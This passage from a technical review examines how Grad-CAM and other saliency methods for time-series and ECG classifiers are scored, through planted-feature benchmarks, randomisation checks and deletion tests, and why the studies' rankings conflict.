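A Grad-CAM map can match the network's arithmetic exactly and still score badly, because its cells may be further apart than the planted region is long. In the five-layer ECG network from earlier, the cells are 32 samples apart, and interpolation turns one active cell into a triangle 64 samples wide. For a region of $w$ samples centred on a cell, with cell spacing $d$ and $w \le 2d$, the relevance mass is about

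$$\frac{w}{d} - \frac{w^2}{4d^2} .$$

This gives 15% for a 20 ms event (5 samples) and 63% for a 100 ms event (25 samples). Away from the window's edges, a map without negative values cannot do better at this spacing, because linear interpolation produces a sum of such triangles.

When the 20 ms event lies halfway between two cells, it gets only 8% of the map's total saliency. The event's position changes the precision-recall area even more, although the network's reasoning stays the same. The area is 1 when the event is centred on the only active cell, because the five planted samples then have the five highest values. When the event lies halfway between two equally active cells, the map is flat across 33 samples, only five of them planted, and the area falls to 0.15.

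Widening the region by one and a half cell spacings on each side would remove this penalty but also hide the advantage of methods that locate the event more precisely. A fair comparison therefore needs scores for both the original and the widened region.

### Right time, wrong channel

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) introduced the first large benchmark of this kind for signals with several channels in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They built 70 synthetic datasets from different layouts of the planted region and seven kinds of background. Each signal had 50 channels and 50 time steps. In most layouts, they added 1 to every value in the region for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They applied ten saliency methods, none of them Grad-CAM, to two recurrent networks, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. They reported results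 only for models with over 95% accuracy.

The maps generally highlighted the right time steps, but at those times they marked almost every channel, including those that carried no information. The type of network affected the scores more than the choice of method did. The maps became much clearer when Ismail and colleagues fed the same kind of data to a network as one long single-channel series, or to an ordinary image network as a picture. They concluded that the methods conflate time and channel when the input has both, but they did not identify the mathematical cause.

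They also masked the highlighted values, replacing them with new values from the known background distribution. On an ordinary LSTM, this lowered accuracy no faster than masking at random. In most cases, the methods that lowered accuracy fastest had the worst precision and recall. Five years later, Baer and colleagues found a similar disagreement between planted-feature tests and deletion tests.

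Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, separates the two questions. It sets all channels at one time step to zero, recomputes the map, and adds up the absolute changes:

$$\Delta_t = \sum_{i,u} \big|R_{i,u}(X) - R_{i,u}(\bar X)\big| ,$$

where $\bar X$ is the masked signal and the sum runs over every channel $i$ and time step $u$. If $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold, the procedure masks one channel at a time and measures the change in the same way. The final value for a channel and time step is the product of the two changes.

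Rescaling raised the precision-recall score for input gradients on the convolutional network from 0.331 to 0.399 when the region stayed in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. These scores weight each value by its saliency, so they are not comparable with the areas in the earlier example. The improvement is modest for the extra computation required. If ten of the 50 time steps pass the threshold, one explanation needs 550 extra maps.

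Grad-CAM normally gives one value per time step for all channels, so it doesn't distinguish between channels and cannot highlight the wrong one at the right time. Rescaling could in principle distinguish them, because it needs only the total change in a map when a channel is masked, and masking a channel changes a Grad-CAM map. Ismail and colleagues did not try rescaling with Grad-CAM.

### Grad-CAM on simulated EEG

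Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, tested Grad-CAM and 11 other methods. They simulated one-second windows from 62 electrodes at 250 samples per second. In the timing task, one class had a 50 ms peak about 60 ms into the window, and another had a 100 ms peak at about 900 ms. The other two classes had a 100 ms trough at about 500 ms, each from a different group of brain locations. With 10,000 windows per class, accuracy ranged from 99.5% with the least noise to 73.7% with the most.

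DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value for a baseline input, had the highest relevance mass. Layer-wise relevance propagation and input times gradient came next. Grad-CAM and two of its variants, Grad-CAM++ and ScoreCAM, were near the bottom. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal attribute this to the pooling layers and the interpolation, which leave the map with little temporal resolution.

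That is probably only part of the reason. The network's four pooling layers leave the cells of the last feature map about 64 ms apart. If the planted regions were as long as the stated widths, this spacing would cap the relevance mass at 39% to 63% for the 50 ms peak, depending on where it fell between cells, and at 74% to 95% for the 100 ms deflections. In another task, the classes differed in the frequency of a burst lasting 400 to 600 ms, which covers at least six cells. The spacing should hardly have mattered there, but Grad-CAM was again among the worst methods.

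The receptive field is another likely cause. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal chose filters that made it cover at least half the window, so feature-map cells far from a deflection could still respond to the deflection. The network's head also flattens the feature maps into a dense layer, and two of the classes in the timing task differ mainly in when a similar peak occurs. To separate them, the head can give the same feature map a positive weight for a class at 60 ms and a negative weight at 900 ms, which a Grad-CAM map cannot show. The task is therefore close to a worst case for Grad-CAM, and the result may not apply to networks that end in global average pooling.

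The ranking was reversed for locating the relevant electrodes. Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM matched the true pattern across the scalp best, although Grad-CAM's score fell faster than those of other methods at the highest noise level. Locating electrodes this way requires feature maps that still have an electrode axis, which many EEG networks lack in their last layer.

The study also included randomisation tests, which replace the trained weights with random ones or train the network on shuffled labels, then check whether the map changes. Grad-CAM's maps changed a lot, as they should. Input-gradient maps located the planted signals fairly well but looked much the same after randomisation. A map can therefore score well on localisation while barely depending on what the network learned, perhaps because a planted peak stands out in the signal anyway. Comparing each map's score with the score of a map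 from an untrained network would reveal such cases.

This evidence about Grad-CAM is still thin. It comes from a 2023 test of one small convolutional network. Neither Ismail and colleagues, in earlier work, nor Baer and colleagues, in later work, tested Grad-CAM. The dCAM study, which also used planted patterns, adds some evidence about the closely related CAM, but mainly about which channel CAM marks.

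### Does an accurate network have to use the whole pattern?

All these scores assume that a highly accurate model probably relies on the planted pattern if nothing else separates the classes (Baer, 2026). Baer's Python package, *xaitimesynth*, generates such signals with one or more channels, records the planted region in each, and computes eight scores, including relevance mass and the area under the precision-recall curve. Until now, each research group has written its own generator, which makes results hard to compare. The package contains no saliency methods, and Baer reports no results for Grad-CAM or any other method.

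One of its scores, the pointing game, measures only whether the map's highest value falls in the region. Cell spacing affects this score, but blur does not. With cells 32 samples apart and an event of five samples, the nearest cell lies inside the event only 16% of the time.

The assumption does not specify how much of the pattern the network needs. In the larger layouts of Ismail and colleagues, more than 875 of the 2,500 values contain class information. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the sign of the sum of three of those values would classify almost 96% of signals correctly. A network could therefore pass the 95% threshold using only three values from the planted region. A faithful map of that network would have a relevance mass of 1 and a recall of about 0.3%. Ismail and colleagues recognised that a model might not need every informative value, which is partly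 why they also measured accuracy after masking.

In their 2025 experiments, Baer and colleagues planted a raised level in noise 150 time steps long. The level lasted 30 steps in one class and 60 in the other. InceptionTime classified every test signal correctly, but its occlusion maps for the longer class scored −0.18 on the rescaled area, worse than chance. On pulses of two different heights, the same type of network was only 72% accurate, yet its input-gradient maps scored 0.57 and 0.75. Baer and colleagues suggest that maps of a raised level concentrate on its edges, where the signal changes. The edges would be enough to measure the level's length. For the shorter class, some of the evidence lies outside the planted region, because the network has to detect that the level has already dropped.

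Preparing the data can also make the background differ between classes. Baer and colleagues standardise their signals before training. If this means giving each signal a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a longer raised section lowers the rest of the signal more. For a raised section of height 2 in noise with standard deviation 1, the background averages about −0.3 in the class with 30 raised steps and −0.6 in the class with 60. A network could use that difference, and a faithful map would then mark background samples that the test counts as errors.

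Turbé and colleagues raised similar objections to the 2020 benchmark. They argued that a constant shift lets a model learn a static property such as the mean, and that a model may use only part of the planted information, or information outside it. Their own dataset forces a network to compare patterns over time and across channels. Each signal has six channels of 500 time steps, and every channel contains a slow sine wave. Two randomly chosen channels also contain a faster sine wave for 100 steps, with frequencies $f_1$ and $f_2$ between 10 and 50. The other channels may contain a square wave as a distraction. The class depends on whether $f_1 + f_2$ is at least 60.

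This task is much harder to solve with a shortcut, but a network can still classify some samples from one wave. If $f_1$ is 50, the sum is at least 60 whatever $f_2$ is. Turbé and colleagues scored maps with their corruption test rather than by overlap with the planted waves, and they did not include Grad-CAM.

### The answer depends on the model

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, make the general objection that if the correct explanation is fixed for each input, the score cannot account for which features a particular model used. Suppose two networks classify raised levels equally well, one from the rising edge and the other from the falling edge. Faithful maps for the two networks should differ, but a test with a fixed region gives the same map the best score for both.

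In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) studied groups of models that perform about equally well. They showed that models can make identical predictions in different ways, and that comparing explanations with an ideal explanation hides these differences.

Their alternative, AXE, measures whether the features marked as important can predict the model's output. For each input, it finds the most similar examples in the dataset using only the top few features, then checks whether the model's outputs for those examples match its output for the input. They tested AXE on ten models with a hidden dependence on a protected attribute such as race. AXE gave the accurate explanation a better score than the misleading ones every time, whereas two scores based on altering inputs did so in half of the comparisons.

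These experiments used tabular data, where a column means the same thing in every row. If a pattern occurs at a random time in each signal, sample 200 may be part of the pattern in one example and noise in the next, so finding neighbours by their values at sample 200 is pointless. AXE also cannot distinguish between two patterns that always occur together, since both predict the output equally well.

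Planted features are still useful despite this objection, because researchers can check what the network used. They know the background $n$ and the pattern $f$ separately, so they can remove the pattern and leave ordinary background instead of an artificial gap. They can also insert only the rising edge, or put the other class's pattern into the same noise. If the output depends only on the edge, that is the region a map should mark. Any standardisation during these checks has to keep the original mean and scale, or changing the pattern will also change the background.

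### Features without a location in time

Sometimes the class depends on a property of the whole window, such as its dominant frequency, phase or trend. In that case no set of time steps is the right answer, so localisation scores over time do not apply.

*What about the Latent Space?* (Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi, 2023) compared planted patterns with properties of the whole signal. In four of the ten experiments, the class depended on a pattern covering a fifth of the signal, at the start, middle, end or a random position. In the other six, the whole signal was built from one or ten sine waves, and the class depended on frequency, phase or amplitude. The paper tested integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and Kernel SHAP, as well as the attention weights of one recurrent network, but not Grad-CAM.

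The maps were not interpretable when the class depended on one of these whole-window properties. *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance*, an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, describes this failure as systematic. Poor learning does not explain it, because their plain convolutional network was 96% accurate on both frequency and phase and almost 100% on amplitude, compared with only 62% on the short patterns. They found the same problem in vibration recordings from machine bearings, where the relevant frequencies are known.

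It is less clear whether the maps themselves were wrong, because a map can divide the class score correctly and still be impossible to read. For example, a classifier's score might be the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the window. If the signal rises steadily and is measured from its mean, each sample contributes in proportion to the square of its distance from the middle of the window, so the first and last fifths together produce 78% of the score. A faithful map would be bright at both ends and dark in the middle, and a reader would probably look for two events.

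When a classifier with a pooled head is tested on a steady oscillation, a filter that measures the oscillation's strength may respond about equally at every time step. The correct Grad-CAM map is then flat, and peaks would appear only if the plot were scaled to the map's own range.

Schröder and colleagues recommend comparing several kinds of map. They suggest that if only one segment stands out, a local pattern probably decided the class. This rule can mislead, as the time maps for the heartbeat classifier described at the start highlighted the main spike even where the signal's mean was the most relevant component. If the maps make no sense, Schröder and colleagues suggest using a counterfactual, a similar signal that the model assigns to the other class. Plotting the original signal with its counterfactual showed the difference in height or phase directly. In their published abstract,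 they name integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the attention mechanism as the best candidates for further development.

Another option is to explain the same model in terms of frequencies. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, do this without retraining. Let $F$ be a reversible transformation, such as the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. For a model $M$ trained on ordinary signals, they define

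$$M'(z) = M\big(F^{-1}(z)\big), \qquad z = F(x) .$$

The new model takes frequencies as input, converts them back to a signal, and passes that signal to the old model. Its predictions are the same, but an input gradient or an occlusion map now has one value per frequency. Vielhaben and colleagues made frequency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, and this approach extends their idea to other methods. It also makes localisation scores possible again. If the classes differ only between 14 and 30 Hz, relevance mass can measure how much of the map lies in that band.

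Rezaei and Liu tested nine methods, not including Grad-CAM, on two networks and eight datasets. They zeroed everything the map marked and counted how often the predicted class changed. With a ResNet and DeepLIFT on the engine recordings in FordA, the class changed for 52% of signals in the time domain and 97% in the frequency domain. The 52% is not very informative, because seven of the nine methods scored 51% or 52%. One would expect such scores if a nearly erased signal always got the same label, since the dataset has two classes of similar size, but this could not produce the 97%.

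Frequency was not always the best choice. On one ECG dataset, DeepLIFT changed 4% of predictions over time, 44% over frequencies and 100% when the input was the change from each sample to the next. The results also depended on the network. With InceptionTime on FordA, DeepLIFT changed no predictions in any domain, while integrated gradients changed 42% over time and 90% over frequencies.

This approach does not help with Grad-CAM, which uses feature maps inside the network, after the inverse transform. The network receives the same signal, so its feature maps, gradients and Grad-CAM map are unchanged, and the map still has one value per moment. A Grad-CAM map over frequencies requires a network whose feature maps have a frequency axis, such as one trained on spectrograms, which show how the frequencies in a signal change over time. For a network trained on raw signals, identifying the frequency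 requires an input-based method.

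## How Grad-CAM scores against other methods on real signals

Grad-CAM's ranking on recorded signals has varied between studies. Löffler and colleagues found it among the best of nine methods at finding samples that the prediction depends on, while Arends and colleagues found it the worst of twelve on ECGs. Both studies altered the highlighted samples, as in a deletion test, and also ran a randomisation test and measured how stable the maps were.

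### The randomisation test

A map can help someone debug a network only if it depends on the network's weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate this with the linear function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient map, $(w_1, w_2)$, changes with the weights. To test a real network, they replace its trained weights with random ones and compare the maps for the same input before and after. They randomise all the layers at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the output layer towards the input. They also train a second network on shuffled labels and check that its maps differ from those of the network trained on the correct labels.

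Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes the maps of the two failing methods as independent of the weights and the training data. The result can depend on how researchers measure similarity between maps. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that, for some methods, a similarity measure separated the maps before and after randomisation even though they looked almost the same.

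*Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls the test a necessary condition for any explanation method, but it is not a sufficient one. Reversing an exact map in time moves the colour for the first second of the window to the last. The reversed map still depends on every weight, so it passes the test, but it highlights the wrong end of the signal.

A correct map can also fail a sanity check that compares it with the map of a random network. If a window contains one heartbeat on a flat line, a trained network may rely on the QRS complex, while random filters respond to it because it is tall and steep. The two maps will look alike even if the trained network's map is right. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) showed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result of the check depends on the data. They made images that each contained a shape and a digit, and trained one network to recognise the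 shape and another the digit. A good map should mark whichever object decides the label, and should differ from the map of a random network. On tasks of this kind, guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did. An ECG version could use recordings in which a calibration pulse and a change in the ST segment vary independently, with one network trained to detect each.

Averaging correlations over many maps can make a method look more dependent on the weights than it is. *X-Beat* (2026), which classifies images of ECGs, reports a mean correlation of −0.038 between the Grad-CAM maps of its trained network and those of a random one. The mean could be near zero because the maps are unrelated, or because they mark the same place but with the same sign in some pairs and opposite signs in others. In a random network with a pooled head, most feature maps may peak at the QRS complex.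 The raw map is then roughly that peak multiplied by a sum of random weights, which is negative in half of random networks. Correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, for example, would then average to zero. Reporting the mean absolute correlation as well would distinguish the two cases.

### Stability under noise and retraining

One way to test stability is to add a little noise to the signal and measure how much the map changes. If the map changes a lot while the network's output hardly moves, the map may be unreliable. Another way is to retrain the network from different random starting weights and compare the maps. Differences between these maps are harder to interpret, because faithful maps of two equally accurate networks can differ.

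A stable map can be consistently wrong. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found that one image network's Grad-CAM maps were highly stable, but removing the highlighted pixels lowered the network's confidence only slowly. The paper suggests that these maps may always mark the same irrelevant region.

Balestra and colleagues found a more extreme case with signals when they moved a series to different positions within a longer input. The input also had three channels of pure noise, so the real series made up only 15% of it. On a dataset of power demand, the points of the series had almost the same ranking in an LSTM's permutation maps at every position, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But the highest values in those maps covered only 4% of the series in one position and none of it in the other two. Choosing points at random would have covered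 about 15%.

Balestra and colleagues also swapped the real series with a noise channel and retrained the networks. The importance should have moved with the series. Rank correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.97 for the LSTM but only from 0.07 to 0.68 for the convolutional network. Neither experiment included Grad-CAM.

### Nine methods on public datasets

Löffler and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with input gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME and Kernel SHAP. They used six public classification datasets, including the engine recordings FordA and FordB, and two kinds of convolutional network. One was an FCN variant that uses a stride of 1 throughout and takes the maximum of each feature map over time instead of the mean. The other was a temporal convolutional network (TCN) with eight layers and global pooling.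 Including a task in which networks label every time step, the study had 729 experiments and used six kinds of score.

They tested faithfulness in two ways. The single-sample version replaces the highest-ranked samples, up to a fifth of the input, with the dataset's mean at the same time step, and averages the class probability over the replacement steps. The segment version replaces one stretch around the map's highest value with mean values and records the fall in class probability. Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM did best on the single-sample version, with plain Grad-CAM slightly ahead, but both scored comparatively low on the segment version.

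The two versions measure different quantities, an average over many steps and a single fall in probability. The generally higher single-sample scores therefore don't support Löffler and colleagues' conclusion that the methods find individual features well but miss longer patterns. The change in Grad-CAM's position relative to the other methods is better evidence, because it compares methods within each version. Even so, a random map scored 0.57 on the single-sample version for the TCN on FordB. Löffler and colleagues considered this high enough to cast doubt on the other methods' faithfulness, and left the explanation to future work.

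The randomisation test randomised the layers cumulatively from the output and averaged the structural similarity (a measure that compares local patterns) between the original map and each new one. Guided Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation often gave similar maps after randomisation. Input gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP consistently did well. But LIME and Kernel SHAP use random sampling, so two runs on the same network can also give different maps, and a purely random map passes this test easily. Running each method twice on the trained network would show how much of the change comes from the new weights.

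Grad-CAM was strongest at separating classes, measured by the cosine similarity between the maps for the most likely and least likely classes. The final ReLU probably helps. If the raw maps for two classes are (2, −1, 0) and (−2, 1, 0), the ReLU turns them into (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which share no highlighted cells. Class separation helps a reader tell which class a highlight belongs to, but two maps can be completely different and both be in the wrong place.

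Grad-CAM was also relatively stable under noise, as were layer-wise relevance propagation and Kernel SHAP, whereas input gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were less so. With $M(x)$ for the map of signal $x$, the measure is

$$\max_{\|\hat x - x\| \le a} \big\|M(\hat x) - M(x)\big\| ,$$

the largest change in the map that noise of size at most $a$ produced. Halving every value in a map halves this number, so a fair comparison needs all maps on one scale.

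Guided Grad-CAM gave very similar maps for different signals of the same class but did poorly on the randomisation test. A map that mostly follows the waveform will give this combination of results whenever the signals of a class look alike.

In the labelling task, a network used motion and magnetic sensor data to mark when a worker was using an electric screwdriver. Grad-CAM's highlights matched the labelled periods almost perfectly and scored far better than those of the other methods. But, as with the network that outlined the heart's left ventricle, feature maps near the output would resemble the labels anyway. Löffler and colleagues warn that this score means little unless the map is already known to be faithful.

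No two scores were strongly correlated, and no method did well on all of them. Löffler and colleagues recommend checking single-sample faithfulness and the randomisation test first.

### Ninety ECG networks

Arends and colleagues used 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients. Each network received one median beat instead of the full ten seconds. The recording equipment computes this representative heartbeat by aligning the beats of a recording. Each median beat had eight leads, sampled 500 times per second. For each of nine diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation and first-degree atrioventricular block, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights. The mean AUROC (the AUC described earlier) was above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

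They then altered the 1,351 test ECGs in 30 steps. Each step replaced 1% of the data points, starting with those that had the highest absolute map values, so 30% had changed by the end. The new values were linearly interpolated from neighbouring points, with added Gaussian noise ($\sigma = 0.25$). The networks were not retrained.

| Map used to choose the data points | AUROC after replacing 30% |
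|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| DeepLIFT-SHAP, input times gradient, input gradient | about 0.65 |
| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

The networks still classified well after losing the 30% of the data that Grad-CAM ranked highest, but their accuracy fell to chance when the data SmoothGrad ranked highest was removed. Arends and colleagues take this as a sign that Grad-CAM's maps are only weakly connected to what the networks rely on.

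The randomisation test ranked the methods in almost the opposite order to the perturbation test. It used one network for atrial fibrillation and randomised its layers from the output backwards. Within three steps, every method's maps had lost much of their correlation with the originals. The correlation ended near zero for most methods, including Grad-CAM, but did not reach zero for input gradients, SmoothGrad or guided backpropagation, even when all the weights were random. SmoothGrad, which did best in the perturbation test, therefore draws part of its map from something other than the learned weights.

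In the test by Arends and colleagues, the correlation for Guided Grad-CAM also ended near zero, although Löffler and colleagues found that the method's maps often changed little. Differences in measurement may have contributed to this. Arends and colleagues followed an ordinary correlation until all the weights were random, while Löffler and colleagues averaged structural similarity over all the steps, including those that left most layers intact.

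Retraining the networks from different initialisations changed the maps considerably. For most methods, the mean correlation between the resulting maps was between 0.41 and 0.65. SmoothGrad had the highest, at 0.82, and Guided Grad-CAM the lowest, at 0.29. SmoothGrad's high correlation is partly due to the problem found in the randomisation test. If its maps for a trained network share some structure with its maps for a random one, its maps for two trained networks will share that structure too.

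Grad-CAM's correlations varied the most, with a standard deviation of 0.39, possibly because its maps have few cells. The correlation between two unrelated series of $n$ independent values has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.38 for eight cells and 0.10 for 100.

The network's description suggests that the cells were indeed far apart. It implies that the network halves the length every two of its 22 layers, or at least ten times, which would put the last layer's cells 1,024 samples, or two seconds, apart. A median beat is usually shorter than that, so the last layer would have a single cell and its map would be flat. Arends and colleagues report correlations for Grad-CAM, which a flat map could not produce, so its maps must have had several cells. Either they came from an earlier layer or the network halves the length less often than the description implies. Even with five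 halvings, the cells would be 64 ms apart, and a QRS complex would span only one or two of them.

### A more favourable ECG result

*Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* (Fatima, Abadian and colleagues, 2026) reports much better scores for a network that sorts single heartbeats into five types. Removing the 20% of features that the maps ranked highest cut the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for random removal. Restoring the top 30% brought back 91.3% of the confidence. Randomising the weights reduced the maps' rank correlation with the originals to 0.18. Noise at a tenth of the signal's power lowered the QRS complex's share of the importance only slightly, from 61.4% to 58.9%.

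These numbers are weak evidence about Grad-CAM, because Fatima and colleagues used both Grad-CAM and integrated gradients but did not score them separately. They compared only with random removal, which even the height map described earlier would probably beat. The article itself also warrants caution, because it gives two different F1 scores for the same class of beats (0.70 and 0.77) and its discussion contains a leftover drafting remark about looking like a high-quality journal section.

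### What differs between the conflicting studies

The studies that altered highlighted samples differ from one another in several ways. The comparison by Šimić and colleagues, described earlier, is useful because it tested Grad-CAM with two segment lengths.

| Test | What it replaces | Replacement | Grad-CAM's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Löffler and colleagues, single samples | Up to 20% of the samples | Dataset mean at that time | Among the best |
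| Löffler and colleagues, segment | One stretch around the map's peak | Mean values | Comparatively low |
| Šimić and colleagues, short segments | Half the signal, in pieces of 2.5% | 23 kinds | Behind feature ablation |
| Šimić and colleagues, long segments | Half the signal, in pieces of 10% | 23 kinds | Ahead of feature ablation |
| Arends and colleagues | 30% of the data points | Interpolation with noise | Worst |

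Grad-CAM did very well in one test that altered single samples and very badly in another, so the size of the altered unit cannot fully explain its scores. But within each of the first two studies, Grad-CAM's rank changed with the size of the unit while the networks and data stayed the same, which suggests that size is one cause.

It is harder to explain why longer segments helped Grad-CAM in the study by Šimić and colleagues, as one would expect for a blurred map, but the segment version hurt it in the study by Löffler and colleagues. That version alters only one stretch of the signal. If an engine recording contains ten similar bursts, removing one leaves nine, even if the map located it accurately. Löffler and colleagues found that segment scores on FordA were low for every method, and they suspect that the evidence there is not in one connected stretch. Their test changed both the unit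 of replacement and the amount replaced, and the amount may matter more.

Wide cell spacing cannot explain Grad-CAM's low segment score for the FCN, which has a stride of 1 and almost one cell per sample. It could plausibly explain the result of Arends and colleagues, whose network shortens the signal repeatedly. Repeating the perturbation with Grad-CAM maps from several layers of one ECG network would test this.

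### The dataset and the replacement value

The dataset's influence on scores has the broadest support. Löffler and colleagues found that the dataset affected scores far more than the choice between FCN and TCN. But when they removed each dataset's overall effect, the methods' relative scores changed little. A difficult dataset thus mostly lowered all methods' scores together, so differences between datasets would better explain why scores vary between studies than why rankings do.

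Other studies show rankings that change with the data. Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, ran deletion tests on 20 public datasets with six methods, which did not include Grad-CAM. DeepLIFT-SHAP did best on convolutional networks, and Shapley value sampling did best on recurrent networks and transformers. Several methods succeeded on some datasets and failed on others. Results also varied from signal to signal. On a synthetic dataset, corrupting the 15% of points that DeepLIFT-SHAP ranked highest lowered the output by 66% on average, but hardly at all for some signals.

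In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) found that the same saliency method can score best for one heart condition and worst for another. They trained one network for each of four conditions and measured how much of each map's relevance fell in the region that clinical guidelines tell doctors to inspect. For right bundle branch block, which changes the QRS complex, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation placed 97.0% of its relevance in that region, the best of 13 methods. For ischaemia, which changes the low-amplitude ST segment, it placed only 4.6% there, the worst result, compared with 38.1% for a random map. Many of the methods track the signal's amplitude, which helps when the evidence has a high amplitude and hurts when it is close to zero. The comparison did not include Grad-CAM, and it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a network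 might detect ischaemia without using the ST segment.

*Explainable Deep Learning for Medical Time Series Data* (Frick, Glüge and colleagues, 2021) used synthetic signals to show that Grad-CAM can have a similar weakness. When square waves distinguished the two classes, Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients differently, had the highest relevance mass of seven methods, with plain Grad-CAM just behind. When the signals instead had a constant background that dropped to zero in the decisive region, the score of Grad-CAM++ fell sharply, as did those of the other methods. The paper explains that zeros in the input produce zeros in the feature maps, which Grad-CAM uses as multipliers. This is true only if the filters' constants are zero, but a strong response to the background would have much the same effect. The ECG's flat stretches also lie near zero, so Grad-CAM could miss them in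 the same way when a network relies on them.

There is also direct evidence that the choice of replacement value affects the results. Šimić and colleagues found that the best replacement depended on the data and the network. In an experiment on breast scans, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that Grad-CAM and an attention-based method scored best on deletion, but which of the two led depended on the replacement. That network processed images, so the effect may differ in size on signals.

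The replacement used by Arends and colleagues, interpolation with added noise, may have favoured SmoothGrad. If three neighbouring samples are 2, 4 and 6, interpolating the middle one gives 4 again, so only the added noise changes it. When a map selects isolated samples from a smooth signal, the test mainly measures how strongly noise at those samples disturbs the network. SmoothGrad measures something similar, because it averages gradients over noisy copies of the signal. Grad-CAM's highest values form connected blocks, so interpolation replaces the waveform across each block with a straight line. This explanation is a conjecture, because no published experiment has separated the two effects.

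Replacing part of a signal with a straight line can also leave the evidence in place. Atrial fibrillation removes the P wave, so a nearly flat line before the QRS complex preserves that sign of the condition. A map that correctly marked the missing P wave would score badly on such ECGs.

### The network's head and the measure of damage

An inexact Grad-CAM map can score better on deletion than an exact map from another method. The FCN of Löffler and colleagues takes the maximum over time, so only one cell determines each feature map's contribution to the class score. In the earlier example, the activations are 5.0 and 4.9 at two nearly identical abnormal beats, and we assume they are 0.1 elsewhere. HiResCAM marks only the first beat, because the gradient is zero at every other cell. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over time and applies the same weight everywhere, so it marks both beats almost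 equally. A deletion test that follows the Grad-CAM map removes both beats early, and the score falls to 0.1. With the HiResCAM map, the score stays at 4.9 until the test happens to reach the second beat.

Pooling over time may have helped Grad-CAM in the single-sample test, but Löffler and colleagues did not compare pooled heads with flattened ones. Their FCN and TCN scored similarly, but both networks pool over time, so the scores don't show whether pooling helped. A useful experiment would train the same convolutional layers with each type of head and score Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on both.

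The studies also measured damage differently. Löffler and colleagues recorded the probability of the class, while Arends and colleagues recorded AUROC, which depends only on how the outputs rank the ECGs. Suppose a network outputs 0.9 and 0.8 for two ECGs with atrial fibrillation, and 0.3 and 0.1 for two without it. If altering the highlighted samples halves all four outputs, the first measure falls sharply, from a mean of 0.85 to about 0.43 for the two positive ECGs. The AUROC stays at 1, because both positive ECGs still score above both negative ones. Grad-CAM's AUROC of 0.92 therefore shows that the networks could still tell the diagnoses apart, but their outputs may have changed more than the AUROC indicates. Reporting the mean change in output next to the AUROC would show how much they changed.

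### How smooth maps use up the budget

Arends and colleagues allowed every method to alter the same number of data points, so, as noted earlier, scattered samples can disturb a network's early filters more than one block of neighbours does. The difference could be large. Suppose a median beat has 600 samples in each of eight leads, or 4,800 data points, and the first step replaces 48 of them. Grad-CAM gives all leads the same value at each moment, so its 48 points could be six neighbouring time steps in all eight leads. A first-layer filter in this network covers seven time steps and all leads, so those six steps would fall under only 12 of the 600 filter positions, or 2%.

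If a map instead scattered its 48 points at random, about 43% of the filter positions would include at least one of them. After 30 steps, the scattered map would affect nearly every position, while a single block would affect about 31%.

The random map's high score in the study by Löffler and colleagues fits this explanation. Grad-CAM's success in the same test does not necessarily contradict it, because with closely spaced cells Grad-CAM's highest values can be spread over many short peaks. But scattering cannot account for the whole ranking in the ECG study, where SmoothGrad did far more damage than most of the other methods that assign a separate value to each data point, such as integrated gradients.

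Arends and colleagues report no random maps. A suitable one would have the same blur as Grad-CAM's maps and the same value in all eight leads. If randomly placed blocks also lowered the AUROC to 0.92, Grad-CAM's maps would be no better than chance at locating what these networks use. If the random blocks left it at 0.95, Grad-CAM's maps would be better than chance, and the method's last place would partly reflect how many filter positions each method could disturb.
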